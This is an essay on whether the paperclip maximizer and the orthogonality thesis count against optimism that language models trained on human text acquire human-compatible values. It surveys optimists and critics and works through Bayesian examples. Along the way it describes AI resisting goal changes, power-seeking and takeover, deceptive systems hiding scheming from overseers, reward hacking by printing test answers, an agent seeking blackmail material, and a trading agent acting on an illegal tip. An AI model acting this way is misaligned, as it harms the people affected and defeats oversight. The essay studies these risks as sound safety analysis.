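# Do paperclip-style counterexamples engage optimism about values learned from human data?

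## The paperclip maximizer and the view it was meant to refute

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published the example in 2003, and it is now probably the most familiar one in writing about the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom meant it to refute the entailment view, the belief that sufficient intelligence guarantees benevolent or moral goals. If that view were true, nobody would have to worry about the goals of a sufficiently intelligent machine.

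Most people who are hopeful about AI today rely on a different belief, that training on human text and feedback makes human-compatible values likely, though not guaranteed (optimism from human data, for short). Human-compatible values are motives that leave people safe and able to run their own lives even when the system that has those motives is powerful. They need not copy human motives. Bostrom's paperclip example is still used to argue against this newer belief. Whether it is relevant depends on what the example establishes and what it assumes.

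### The thought experiment

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the paperclip example twice, for different purposes. He first uses it when listing ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from ordinary technology. Artificial minds, he writes, need not have humanlike motives, and it seems "perfectly possible" for one to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist any attempt to change it. Later he describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom is therefore claiming that such a mind could exist and, separately, sketching how it might come about. His sketch assumes that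 programmers design a goal and put it in.

The machine would resist a change of goal because an agent judges its options, including rewriting itself, by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips and foresees that a new goal would mean fewer of them, it has a reason to keep the old one. Bostrom makes this point about a friendly machine, arguing that a friend who sets out to become someone who wants to hurt you is no friend, but it applies equally to a machine that wants paperclips. He limits the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, a condition that retellings tend to omit. Humans, with their competing drives, may not have such a goal.

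*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses making paperclips alongside two other pointless goals, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever, and explains why such harmless-sounding aims would be dangerous. Bostrom's reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a very wide range of final goals make it useful to stay in existence, keep one's goals intact, get smarter and acquire resources. A paperclip maximizer could harm people without bearing them any ill will, because they might get in its way and are made of matter it could use. A modest goal doesn't obviously help either, since an agent that wants only 32 paperclips can keep using resources to check that there really are 32.

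Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes the example in a list of possible disasters. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* places it under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at human expense. The machine that makes people smile by working on their facial muscles has a separate entry. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom said that the example didn't have to involve paper clips and could use anything. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), his purpose was to expose the habit of picturing superintelligent machines as particularly clever math nerds. Later users broadened the term. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* applies it to any AI that maximizes a goal not very near to what humans prefer, so objecting that nobody would be silly enough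 to want that many paperclips doesn't answer the example.

### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the example is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so that you can't infer an agent's position on one from its position on the other.

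The words "more or less" in that sentence allow for exceptions. A very dim system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper-length defence of the thesis from Bostrom's own institute, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and others might take five planets' worth of material to write down. He excludes both kinds, which leaves nearly all goals, and defends the thesis for those.

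"In principle" is the larger hedge. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary or human-respecting goal. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with a human-like set of values. That may well be right for a programmer who has to write the goal as code, but it is a separate claim about one method of building an AI, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. The philosopher John Danaher, reviewing Bostrom's later book in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), found little difference between its arguments for the thesis and those of the paper.

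The orthogonality thesis is less gloomy than its reputation suggests. If intelligence and goals are independent, a superintelligence that cares about people is as possible as one that cares about paperclips. Steven Pinker, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, even uses this independence as a reason for calm. He argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so we shouldn't expect a smart machine to want to depose anyone. Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but he would answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would still have reason to seek power.

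### The case for entailment

The everyday version of the entailment view is that a smart enough AI would surely figure out right and wrong. Armstrong lists several academic versions. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent is bound by a principle requiring it to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and András Kornai proposed this as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. Mark Waser argued that certain moralities act as attractors, and that any AI that began with some mild constraints would drift towards them.

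The best argument for the view begins with moral realism, the position that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Suppose that suffering really is bad in this sense, and that heaps of paperclips are not worth having. A mind vastly cleverer than any human would be good at finding truths. To take over the world it would have to know calculus and physics, and it would surely also know truths that no experiment reveals, such as that there are no married bachelors. It would be strange if it could learn all this but not ethics. And a fully rational agent pursues what it sees is worth pursuing over what it sees is not, so the machine would stop making paperclips.

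The moral realist's reply to the paperclip maximizer is better than is usually recognized. In the standard story, the maximizer has to understand human moral philosophy extremely well, if only to manipulate humans, yet it never uses that understanding to question its own goal. The realist grants that this may be true but thinks it is far from obvious.

The realist also has an example to show that a goal can be mistaken. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about who will be in pain, yet most people feel that something has gone wrong with him. If a goal can be mistaken in this way, perhaps thinking harder can correct it, much as people sometimes reason their way out of an inherited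 disgust.

Examples of intelligent people with bad morals do not refute this view. Armstrong opens with the varied morals of great scientists (Darwin was humanitarian, Newton vindictive) as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently. But brilliant philosophers also disagree about whether the mind is physical, and nobody concludes from this that a perfect reasoner would be unable to settle the question.

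Bostrom granted part of the argument in 2003. He wrote that a superintelligence would do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but he did not accept that it would therefore care about ethics.

### What one counterexample does, and what it needs

The entailment view is a claim about every agent there could be. Write I(x) for "x is sufficiently intelligent" and B(x) for "x has benevolent goals". The view is then:

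necessarily, for every x, if I(x) then B(x).

To deny it is to assert:

possibly, there is an x such that I(x) and not B(x).

A single case will do. It doesn't have to exist, because a guarantee covers agents that merely could exist, and it doesn't have to be typical or likely. This is why an absurd example served Bostrom so well. (A claim that benevolence is only likely has a different form, and already leaves room for exceptions.)

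What the case does have to be is possible, and two premises carry most of that weight.

By "intelligent", Bostrom means skilled at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, can be a genius in that sense even if something is wrong with his attitude. Someone could insist that nobody counts as intelligent without reasonable ends, but that would make the view that intelligence entails reasonable ends true by definition, and useless. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, makes this point with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture the energy of a whole star. Refusing to call a machine "intelligent" does not make anyone safer if the machine can build those.

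The other premise is David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that an agent needs a desire as well as a belief to act. On this account, a machine could know that killing is wrong in the way it knows the boiling point of water, and do nothing about it. Many philosophers reject this theory, so Bostrom offers three alternatives that do not depend on it. First, perhaps some beliefs do motivate, but the agent has standing desires strong enough to override them. Second, perhaps very high intelligence does not bring those beliefs with it, because fully grasping a moral truth takes some further faculty that a superb planner could lack. Third, the machine might be so alien inside that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

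Realists reply that skill with means and ends is just a part of general reasoning, and that it would be odd for a general reasoner to be unable to reason about ethics. They answer the point about overriding desires by saying that nobody writes desires into modern AI systems by hand. Training produces whatever desires the systems have, and developers can include ethical material in the training. This second reply may be a good one, but it gives up the entailment view, because it attributes the benevolence to the training data rather than to intelligence.

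Moral realism doesn't imply the entailment view by itself, either. Many realists distinguish reasoning well from responding to the right reasons. Someone with a consistent outlook devoted to paperclips has no contradiction to discover, and further thought may only make the outlook tidier. Parfit's Tuesday man fits this distinction better than he fits the entailment view. Parfit meant the example to show that an agent with consistent preferences and no false beliefs can still be irrational, and nothing in it suggests that a higher IQ would change the man's preferences.

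### Is the agent really possible?

The realist can also reply that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer does not show that one could exist. We can also imagine a reasoner who is flawless on every subject except that it rejects evolution. The description is coherent enough, but it is fair to doubt that a truly general reasoner could be like that. Danaher's own endorsement is hesitant on this point. In an excerpt quoted in another reading-group post, *Superintelligence 9*, he says the maximizer "seems to be logically consistent" and asks readers to agree that we can imagine it.

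This reply is sound against a thought experiment alone, so defenders of orthogonality try to offer more than that. Armstrong starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The reward signal can be changed without changing the rest of the definition. Strictly speaking, AIXI pursues a signal in its own input, which is not quite the same as pursuing paperclips, but it is clever and indifferent, and the refutation requires nothing more. No computer could run AIXI, however, so to reach the real world Armstrong supposes that an AIXI-like agent with some goal G designs the best physically possible agent for G. This step is weaker than the one before, because a determined realist can deny that the AIXI-like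 agent would succeed.

His argument from oracles seems stronger. An oracle is a system that answers factual questions accurately, including questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If one existed, we could connect it to an ordinary, human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about the results of its options and pick whichever serves G best. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. We don't have to imagine an alien psychology to follow this argument. To block it, the realist has to say that no one could ever build an accurate oracle, or that the oracle would stop being accurate when an AI with the wrong sort of goal consulted it.

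Armstrong separates two ways of rejecting orthogonality. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the bolder claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say a smart AI would become moral. An awkward consequence of convergence is that designers with immoral aims would always fail to stop the machine's goals from drifting towards morality, even if they were forewarned and tried hard. Armstrong claims only to have made his thesis more likely, not to have proved it, for machines people could actually build. In a note at the head of an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he sets a smaller aim, saying the paper will have succeeded if it makes believers in automatic morality give positive arguments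 instead of treating their view as the default. He adds that the paper is mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers.

A realist who accepts that the agent is possible can still argue that it would have to be defective. Perhaps a mind can only go on wanting paperclips if some blind spot keeps it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot would limit its intelligence elsewhere. The weak and strong forms of the thesis on Arbital differ on this point. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist or defect, and building it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

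The argument for the strong form starts from a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat, they would do the relevant science, and the pointlessness of the product would not hold them back. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem, so it should be able to plan at least as well. Some goals are hard whatever the payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The weak form is enough to refute the entailment view, but answering the blind-spot theory requires the strong form. The strong form is riskier, because it would be false if keeping a strange goal through long self-examination turned out to be hard in itself.

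Neither form of the thesis predicts what a given way of building machines will produce. The Arbital entry explicitly says that the thesis is not meant to hold for every way of constructing agents. Armstrong goes further and says that its relevance for designers is mainly limited to a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they will have to work at putting good ones in. He mentions that designers might train an AI by having it interact with people, and he expects such methods to focus on a narrow set of possible goals, but he doesn't develop the point.

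### How developers train a language model today

Bostrom discussed a related idea in 2012, when he noted that one could sometimes predict a machine's motives through inheritance. For example, a digital copy of a particular human brain might keep the motives of the original, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it does begin with an enormous amount of human writing.

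The first stage is pre-training. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment. The training procedure compares this prediction with the fragment that came next and adjusts the values slightly to make that fragment more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next fragment | the text so far). It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Nearly all the data at this stage is human text, and it includes writing of all kinds, cruel and kind, confused and expert. The product is a base model, which can continue almost any sort of document.

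Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Usually the developers first train it to imitate sample answers written by people or other models. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more frequent when it is rewarded, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People judge answers directly in the comparisons, but most of the training uses the reward model's predictions of their judgments, which can be wrong.

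Some developers also write a document of principles for how the model should behave, and have a model criticise or rank answers against it. They then train on those judgments. The human contribution is a fairly short text, and the model that interprets it learned language from human text during pre-training.

The last method is training for results, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the model when an automatic check or a grader judges that it has completed a task. For example, a program has to pass its tests, or a mathematical answer has to match the key. Developers mix these methods in different proportions and orders, and training for results has become a large part of how they make models good at programming and long tasks. People still choose the tasks and usually write the checks, but the reward depends on the outcome, and nobody has to have demonstrated or approved the way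 the model reaches it. If the check only compares the program's output on the test cases with the expected answers, a program that recognises those cases and prints the answers gets the same reward as one that works.

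## State what current optimists claim about training on human data

Someone who says that AI will probably turn out well because it learns from people has not yet said anything testable. The claim has four blanks in it. Which training does the speaker mean, and up to what capability does the prediction hold? How closely do the system's values have to match human ones, and how likely is it that they will? With the blanks filled in, the claim looks like this:

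P(values of standard M | training by method T, up to capability C) ≥ p.

In words, if developers train a system by method T and it becomes no more capable than C, its values meet standard M with a probability of at least p. Changing one of these terms can turn an almost obvious claim into a bold prediction. Few people doubt that a chatbot trained on human ratings will usually be polite. It is less certain that a system far cleverer than any human, trained in the same way, would leave people in charge of their own lives.

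Optimists rarely fill in all four blanks in one place, so readers have to collect the answers from scattered remarks. Those answers are easier to understand once you know why optimists expect training on human data to work.

### Why learning from people might produce human values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an early version of the argument in 2020. He argues that networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of a concept like "tree", because the concept keeps what matters about a tree from a distance and drops the rest, such as the position of every molecule. Wentworth expects human values to be roughly this sort of concept, and he gives about a 70 percent chance that systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of them.

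Developers then train the system on human feedback, which is an imperfect measure of what people want. A system that already represents human values could score well by using that representation. But the feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values and noisy enough that the system doesn't learn to predict the raters' mistakes instead. Wentworth gives this second step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Multiplying that by his estimate for the first step gives 7 to 14 percent, and his overall estimate is about 10 percent.

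Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were far more confident in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They reason that values shared by almost everyone in a society cannot be very complex, since children learn them within a few years, so an AI should be able to learn them too. They add that if an AI learns morality first, it will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful. Samin (2023) quotes and disputes these passages in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*.

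They also rely on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step during training. Developers can adjust every connection in a network, which nobody can do to a child's brain. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind the plot. Samin answers that gradient descent only responds to the score. An agent with an unrelated goal would score well if it understood that it needed to for now, so there would be no training pressure to change its goal. They disagree about whether keeping a secret goal would reduce the network's performance.

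Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related argument that what any learner trains on predicts what it will care about. For example, a person raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. They are replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare training to evolution, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and his co-authors reject the comparison because gradient descent acts directly on the whole network, while natural selection can act only through the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life.

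The lending example is weaker than it looks. People may absorb the morals around them because they are born wanting to fit in. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, makes this point against a similar passage in the earlier essay. He finds crediting parents with their children's kindness almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. In his view, kindness comes mostly from evolved drives, and nobody yet knows how to write those down for a machine.

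Another difficulty is that if a network comes to care about whatever developers reward, it will care about people only if the rewards favour that. This general principle about training therefore supports optimism from human data only with an added premise about what developers will reward.

More recent versions rely more on language itself. According to Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), a model cannot predict human text well without absorbing the norms in it, such as that a promise binds the speaker and an accusation calls for a response. The result is a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help relates to harm. Post-training then makes some parts of this prior more prominent and others less, so it doesn't have to install values in a model that has none.

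The essay also suggests that a model may be unable to learn what words mean while staying indifferent to the norms for using them, because use partly determines meaning. This is plausible for thin norms, such as the ones that distinguish a threat from a request, but less plausible for a commitment not to threaten anyone, since a con artist can understand promises without being committed to keeping them. Cosmos Institute replies that thin norms and full moral commitments may lie on one spectrum, but the essay offers this only as a possibility.

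Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agrees that models learn good and bad in pre-training. He adds that training on values quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a region of behaviour that a model settles into easily once nearby. Developers could then use one aligned model to help supervise and align the next.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws the boldest conclusion, that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. The argument starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant to a decision. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible forms, too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model avoids the problem by generating only continuations that are plausible given human writing. Since most authors write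 within ordinary morality, Heylighen argues, a model that discards irrelevant continuations also discards unethical ones. On this view, the model acquires values along with knowledge.

Heylighen applies this to the paperclip example. Suppose a user asks a very intelligent model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, and the model's techniques could in principle turn biological tissue into paperclips. He puts the probability that the model will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero.

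The frame problem shows that any capable system needs some way of ignoring most of its options, but not that this filter must contain human morality. Chess programs discard nearly all possible continuations without any concern for the opponent. Heylighen could answer that chess heuristics don't carry over to the open world, where a model has to rely on patterns learned from people. But burglars have also learned from people, and they can judge very well what is relevant while still acting immorally.

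### The claims side by side

The table lists the claims from strongest to weakest. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement, because a claim can be strong in one column and weak in another.

| Who | Which training | Up to what capability | How close a match | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Prediction of human text, then human feedback | No limit given; his example investigates new molecular techniques | Ethical answers by default | Zero probability of the murderous paperclip plan |
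| Pope and Belrose | Current language models supply the evidence; Belrose extends the claim to other systems | Superhuman | Controllable, and with human values | About 1 percent risk of human extinction from AI |
| Barnett and colleagues | Current methods, with repairs in each new version | Superintelligence, reached by stages | Morally similar to humans | No number |
| Garriga-Alonso | Current language-model training, with more and more reinforcement learning | Today's models and the successors they help to align | Follows the developer's intent | "Fairly convinced"; no number |
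| Cosmos Institute | Prediction of human text, then post-training | Current kinds of language model; unsure whether it will last | Partial | The default expectation; no number |
| Wentworth | Prediction, then human feedback | Powerful AI, perhaps human-level or beyond | Pursues a basically correct model of human values | About 10 percent |

Wentworth comes last because he thought success unlikely, which makes him more a source of the optimists' argument than an optimist himself. But he asks for a much closer match than Cosmos Institute does, so some of the difference between his 10 percent and their "default expectation" comes from their lower standard, not from greater confidence.

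The 1 percent in the second row, which Byrnes reports, is about a different outcome again. Pope and Belrose are estimating the risk of extinction, not the risk that an AI's values turn out badly. If F is a failure of values and E is extinction caused by AI, then

P(E) = P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F).

A 1 percent risk of extinction is consistent with different risks of failure. If only failure can cause extinction, the risk of failure is 1 percent when every failure leads to extinction and 10 percent when one in ten does. Byrnes also questions the last term of the equation. Even if the technical problem has an easy solution, he expects that some people won't use it, and he doesn't think careful reasoning can bring the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover down to 1 percent.

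The match column doesn't show the difference between intent alignment and human-compatible values. Garriga-Alonso claims intent alignment, meaning that a model tries to do what its developers (and usually its users) want. This may help developers to reach human-compatible values, but a model can have it without having those values. One of his examples is a test by Apollo Research, in which a ChatGPT-powered trading agent received an illegal tip about a merger and bought the shares. The agent almost never misbehaved this way when the testers' instructions strongly discouraged it, and did so nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso reasonably reads this as a model trying hard to work out what people want from it. But if a model breaks the law whenever its instructions favour doing so, everyone else's safety depends on what the person giving the instructions wants.

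Barnett and colleagues use another standard, moral similarity to humans. They argue that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that meet it. One reader of the essay objected that a single human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster, probably through ordinary selfishness. If so, a human-like system could still fail to be human-compatible. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, frames the task as controlling AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their labour safely. A system might meet that standard, and so be human-compatible, without sharing much of human morality.

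### How close Heylighen comes to a guarantee

Heylighen gives the paperclip plan a probability of zero, so one counterexample can refute the claim. The counterexample would have to be a language model trained on human text that proposes using people as material. Bostrom's original machine falls outside the claim because programmers designed its goal and put it in.

Heylighen's own paper supports some objections to his view. He allows that a model might have picked up the murderous plan from commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment, which are common online. Standard language models also give every next token a probability above zero, so "zero" can only mean "negligible". More seriously, he describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss with, and he recommends guardrails against this. If ordinary ethics filtered every step of every plan, the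 model would not look for such material.

Elsewhere Heylighen is more careful. He concedes that nothing guarantees the morally preferable choice every time, and that a developer who forced a model to maximize a single measure would risk the old nightmare scenarios (though he thinks such a model would be too overwhelmed by its options to exterminate anyone). These concessions make his view look much more like the others in the table, which are claims about likelihood and allow for exceptions.

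### What "learned human values" can mean

Optimists and critics use "learned human values" to mean three different things. A model could represent human values, meaning it contains the information needed to predict what people would approve of. It could act on those values by default. Or it could keep acting on them under pressure, for example when a user tries to corrupt it, when further training rewards something else, or when it gains enough power to ignore people. Evidence that a model represents human values is often used to support claims about how it would behave under pressure.

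Hardly anyone disputes that an AI can represent human values. Samin, who thinks superintelligent AI could well kill everyone, expects a smart AI to find human values easy to understand and guesses that describing them would take less than a gigabyte. Even a paperclip maximizer needs this knowledge to manipulate people. Samin objects that knowing what humans want doesn't make an AI care about it.

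Language models allow a reply to this that wasn't available against the older thought experiments. As Byrnes explains, a model fresh from pre-training outputs the text it predicts. It doesn't need a desire to imitate, as a person would. If it predicts a kind answer, it gives one, so there is no gap between what it knows and what it does.

But a base model will also give a cruel answer when the context makes one likely. In its essay, Cosmos Institute accepts that anyone can easily steer a base model towards unsafe output, and compares the model to an actor who plays saints and villains equally well, which doesn't make the actor a saint. It answers that this range gives post-training something to select from. That explains why human text helps, but it doesn't show what post-training will select.

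Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, gives an example of how the selection could go wrong. Suppose a model knows that its raters have a thumbs-up button, and that throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy. Marks doesn't think it's obvious whether the model would come to value happy humans or pressed buttons, because both ideas seem about equally simple to a system that knows a lot about the world. Either value would produce the same behaviour until someone found a way to get the button pressed without making anyone happy.

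Keeping values under pressure is harder still. Pope and Belrose describe a moral AI that wants help staying moral, but such an AI must already act on its morality. Samin grants that a sufficiently smart and coherent AI of this kind would protect its values. But he sees no reason for gradient descent to preserve a network's early values while building more capable algorithms, since the new algorithms could score well with many different goals. Cosmos Institute, which is on the optimistic side, says that hostile retraining can remove the effects of post-training with surprisingly little data. The model would still know the norms but no longer follow them.

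Wentworth's estimates roughly follow this division, so anyone who disagrees with his total can see which step they dispute. He put the chance of representation at 70 percent and the chance of training that makes use of it at 10 to 20 percent. His overall estimate was 10 percent, which he cut by about half for the long term, when AIs help design their successors.

Cosmos Institute deserves credit for naming results that would count against its view, but they are limited tests. It says pre-training would have produced no normative structure if changing a prompt's framing did not make base models behave in a more human-like way. This tests representation. It also says human text would contribute little if post-training could align an agent that had never encountered human language, demonstrations or ratings as readily as it aligns a language model. This tests whether human data helps, but the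 data could help a good deal and still not be enough. A more informative prediction is that richer pre-training should improve alignment somewhat "for free", before developers do any extra work on behaviour.

### Which AI, and how capable?

Byrnes's main technical objection is that Pope and Belrose use the properties of current language models as evidence about future AI without saying that future AI would have to be trained in a similar way. He expects a "brain-like" system that keeps learning as it works. Such a system would change whenever it read the morning newspaper, so the results of an experiment on yesterday's version might not hold for today's. It could also reach new ideas by thinking, which would make control over its inputs less reassuring. Byrnes asks the two to say in advance that they would disavow the essay if powerful AI turns out to be like this. He adds that they would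 be conceding only that they need a new argument, not that such an AI is hard to control.

Belrose, speaking for herself in the comments, denies that the case depends on anything like a language model. She thinks it holds as long as developers align a system by adjusting its internals directly, and that they could include continued learning in their experiments. This makes the claim much broader, but it now depends mainly on developers' control over the network and less on what models absorb from human writing. How much control they have is also open to dispute. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a further reply to the essay, points to the huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on in it.

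Marks couldn't tell whether Pope and Belrose meant language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, or far smarter systems, aligned in a laboratory and then released into a world where people could not monitor many of the interactions. He guessed they meant the first. If so, there was little to argue about, because Marks was also very optimistic about models in that range.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the essay does claim to cover "even superhuman AI", on the grounds that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. He thought this would work if each generation could ensure fairly strong alignment in its successor, but not clearly if developers could only get useful labour out of AIs while preventing catastrophe. If every AI smarter than humans were deceptive, and turned on people once its tasks became too hard for them to oversee, each earlier generation would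 look like a success and the process would still fail. Marks agreed, and said he could not accept a risk estimate below 1 percent without a concrete account of how one generation aligns the next.

Two of the later optimists offer at least a partial answer. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to spend a long time in a middle range where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers would see problems in that period and fix them. This assumes the problems would be visible, but Greenblatt's deceptive AIs would hide them. Garriga-Alonso responds to the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them plan a takeover there. That is a reasonable argument about models whose reasoning people can read, but it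 applies less to a later model that can hide its plans.

### Answering the wrong claim

These claims vary enough that refuting one optimist doesn't refute the rest. A single grotesque output would count against Heylighen's claim, but not against that of Cosmos Institute, which expects only partial alignment and says that models inherit "all of us", including the worst. Optimists can make a similar mistake if they refute one strong pessimistic claim and conclude that weaker ones are wrong too. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones. Barnett and his co-authors may well be right that the evidence doesn't support such confidence, but someone who agrees with them could still think the odds are poor.

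Optimists may be tempted to make a strong claim about superintelligence and, when challenged, defend only the weaker claim that today's chatbots are helpful and mostly do as they are told. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* comes close to this when it moves from the growing controllability of models between GPT-1 and GPT-5 to the prospects for far more powerful systems, although its argument about a gradual middle range is meant to connect the two. A reader can check for the switch by filling in the capability blank once for the evidence and once for the conclusion, then looking for an argument that connects them.

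## Work out what a possible case does to a claim about likelihood

A possible exception refutes a guarantee, but it is less obvious what it should do to a claim of likelihood, which allows for exceptions from the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. For comparing two hypotheses it is easiest to write it with odds:

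P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses and E is the evidence. The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however vivid it is.

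### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone divides her confidence among three views about a future system trained on human text and feedback: the entailment view, optimism from human data, and a neutral view on which compatible values are as likely as not.

| View | Credence before | Chance of compatible values on this view | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
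| Entailment | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimism from human data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

Her estimate starts at 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.81. Then a good argument convinces her that a paperclip maximizer is possible. This had a probability of zero on the entailment view, so that view drops out. It had a probability of 1 on the other two views, since neither rules out such a machine. She divides her credences in those two views by 0.7 so that they add up to 1, and her new estimate is 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

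The thought experiment has lowered her estimate by eight percentage points, which is not trivial, but the whole fall comes from giving up entailment. Her credences in optimism and neutrality are still in the ratio 4 to 3. Someone who had never believed in entailment and held the other two views in that ratio would have started at 0.73 and stayed there. In general, if e is the credence in entailment and q is the chance of compatible values given that entailment is false, the estimate falls by e × (1 − q).

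Unlike a possible failure, an actual one would be evidence against the optimist's claim. Suppose developers build one of these systems and it turns out to have incompatible values. The probability of that was 0.1 under optimism and 0.5 under the neutral view, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 5. The odds, which were 4 to 3 in favour of optimism, become 15 to 4 against it. If the failed system was a fair sample of its kind, the probability that the next such system has compatible values drops to about 0.58.

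### If the paperclip maximizer might be impossible

The example treats the possibility of a paperclip maximizer as something she learns for certain, but few philosophical arguments deserve that much trust. Häggström (2021) defends the paperclip case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, but he thinks a paperclip maximizer would be impossible if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but he would not put its probability at zero.

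Uncertainty of this kind changes her total but not the ratio of her credence in optimism to her credence in neutrality. If the argument cuts her credence in entailment from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of to zero, her total is about 0.76 and the ratio is still 4 to 3.

A credence of 0.3 in entailment may look too high. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethicists (philosophers who study what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 percent favoured moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

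He also denies that the combination would guarantee a moral machine. Internalists have always had to account for the amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers but feels no motivation to behave well. They usually answer that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement. Dung seems right that this offers no protection.

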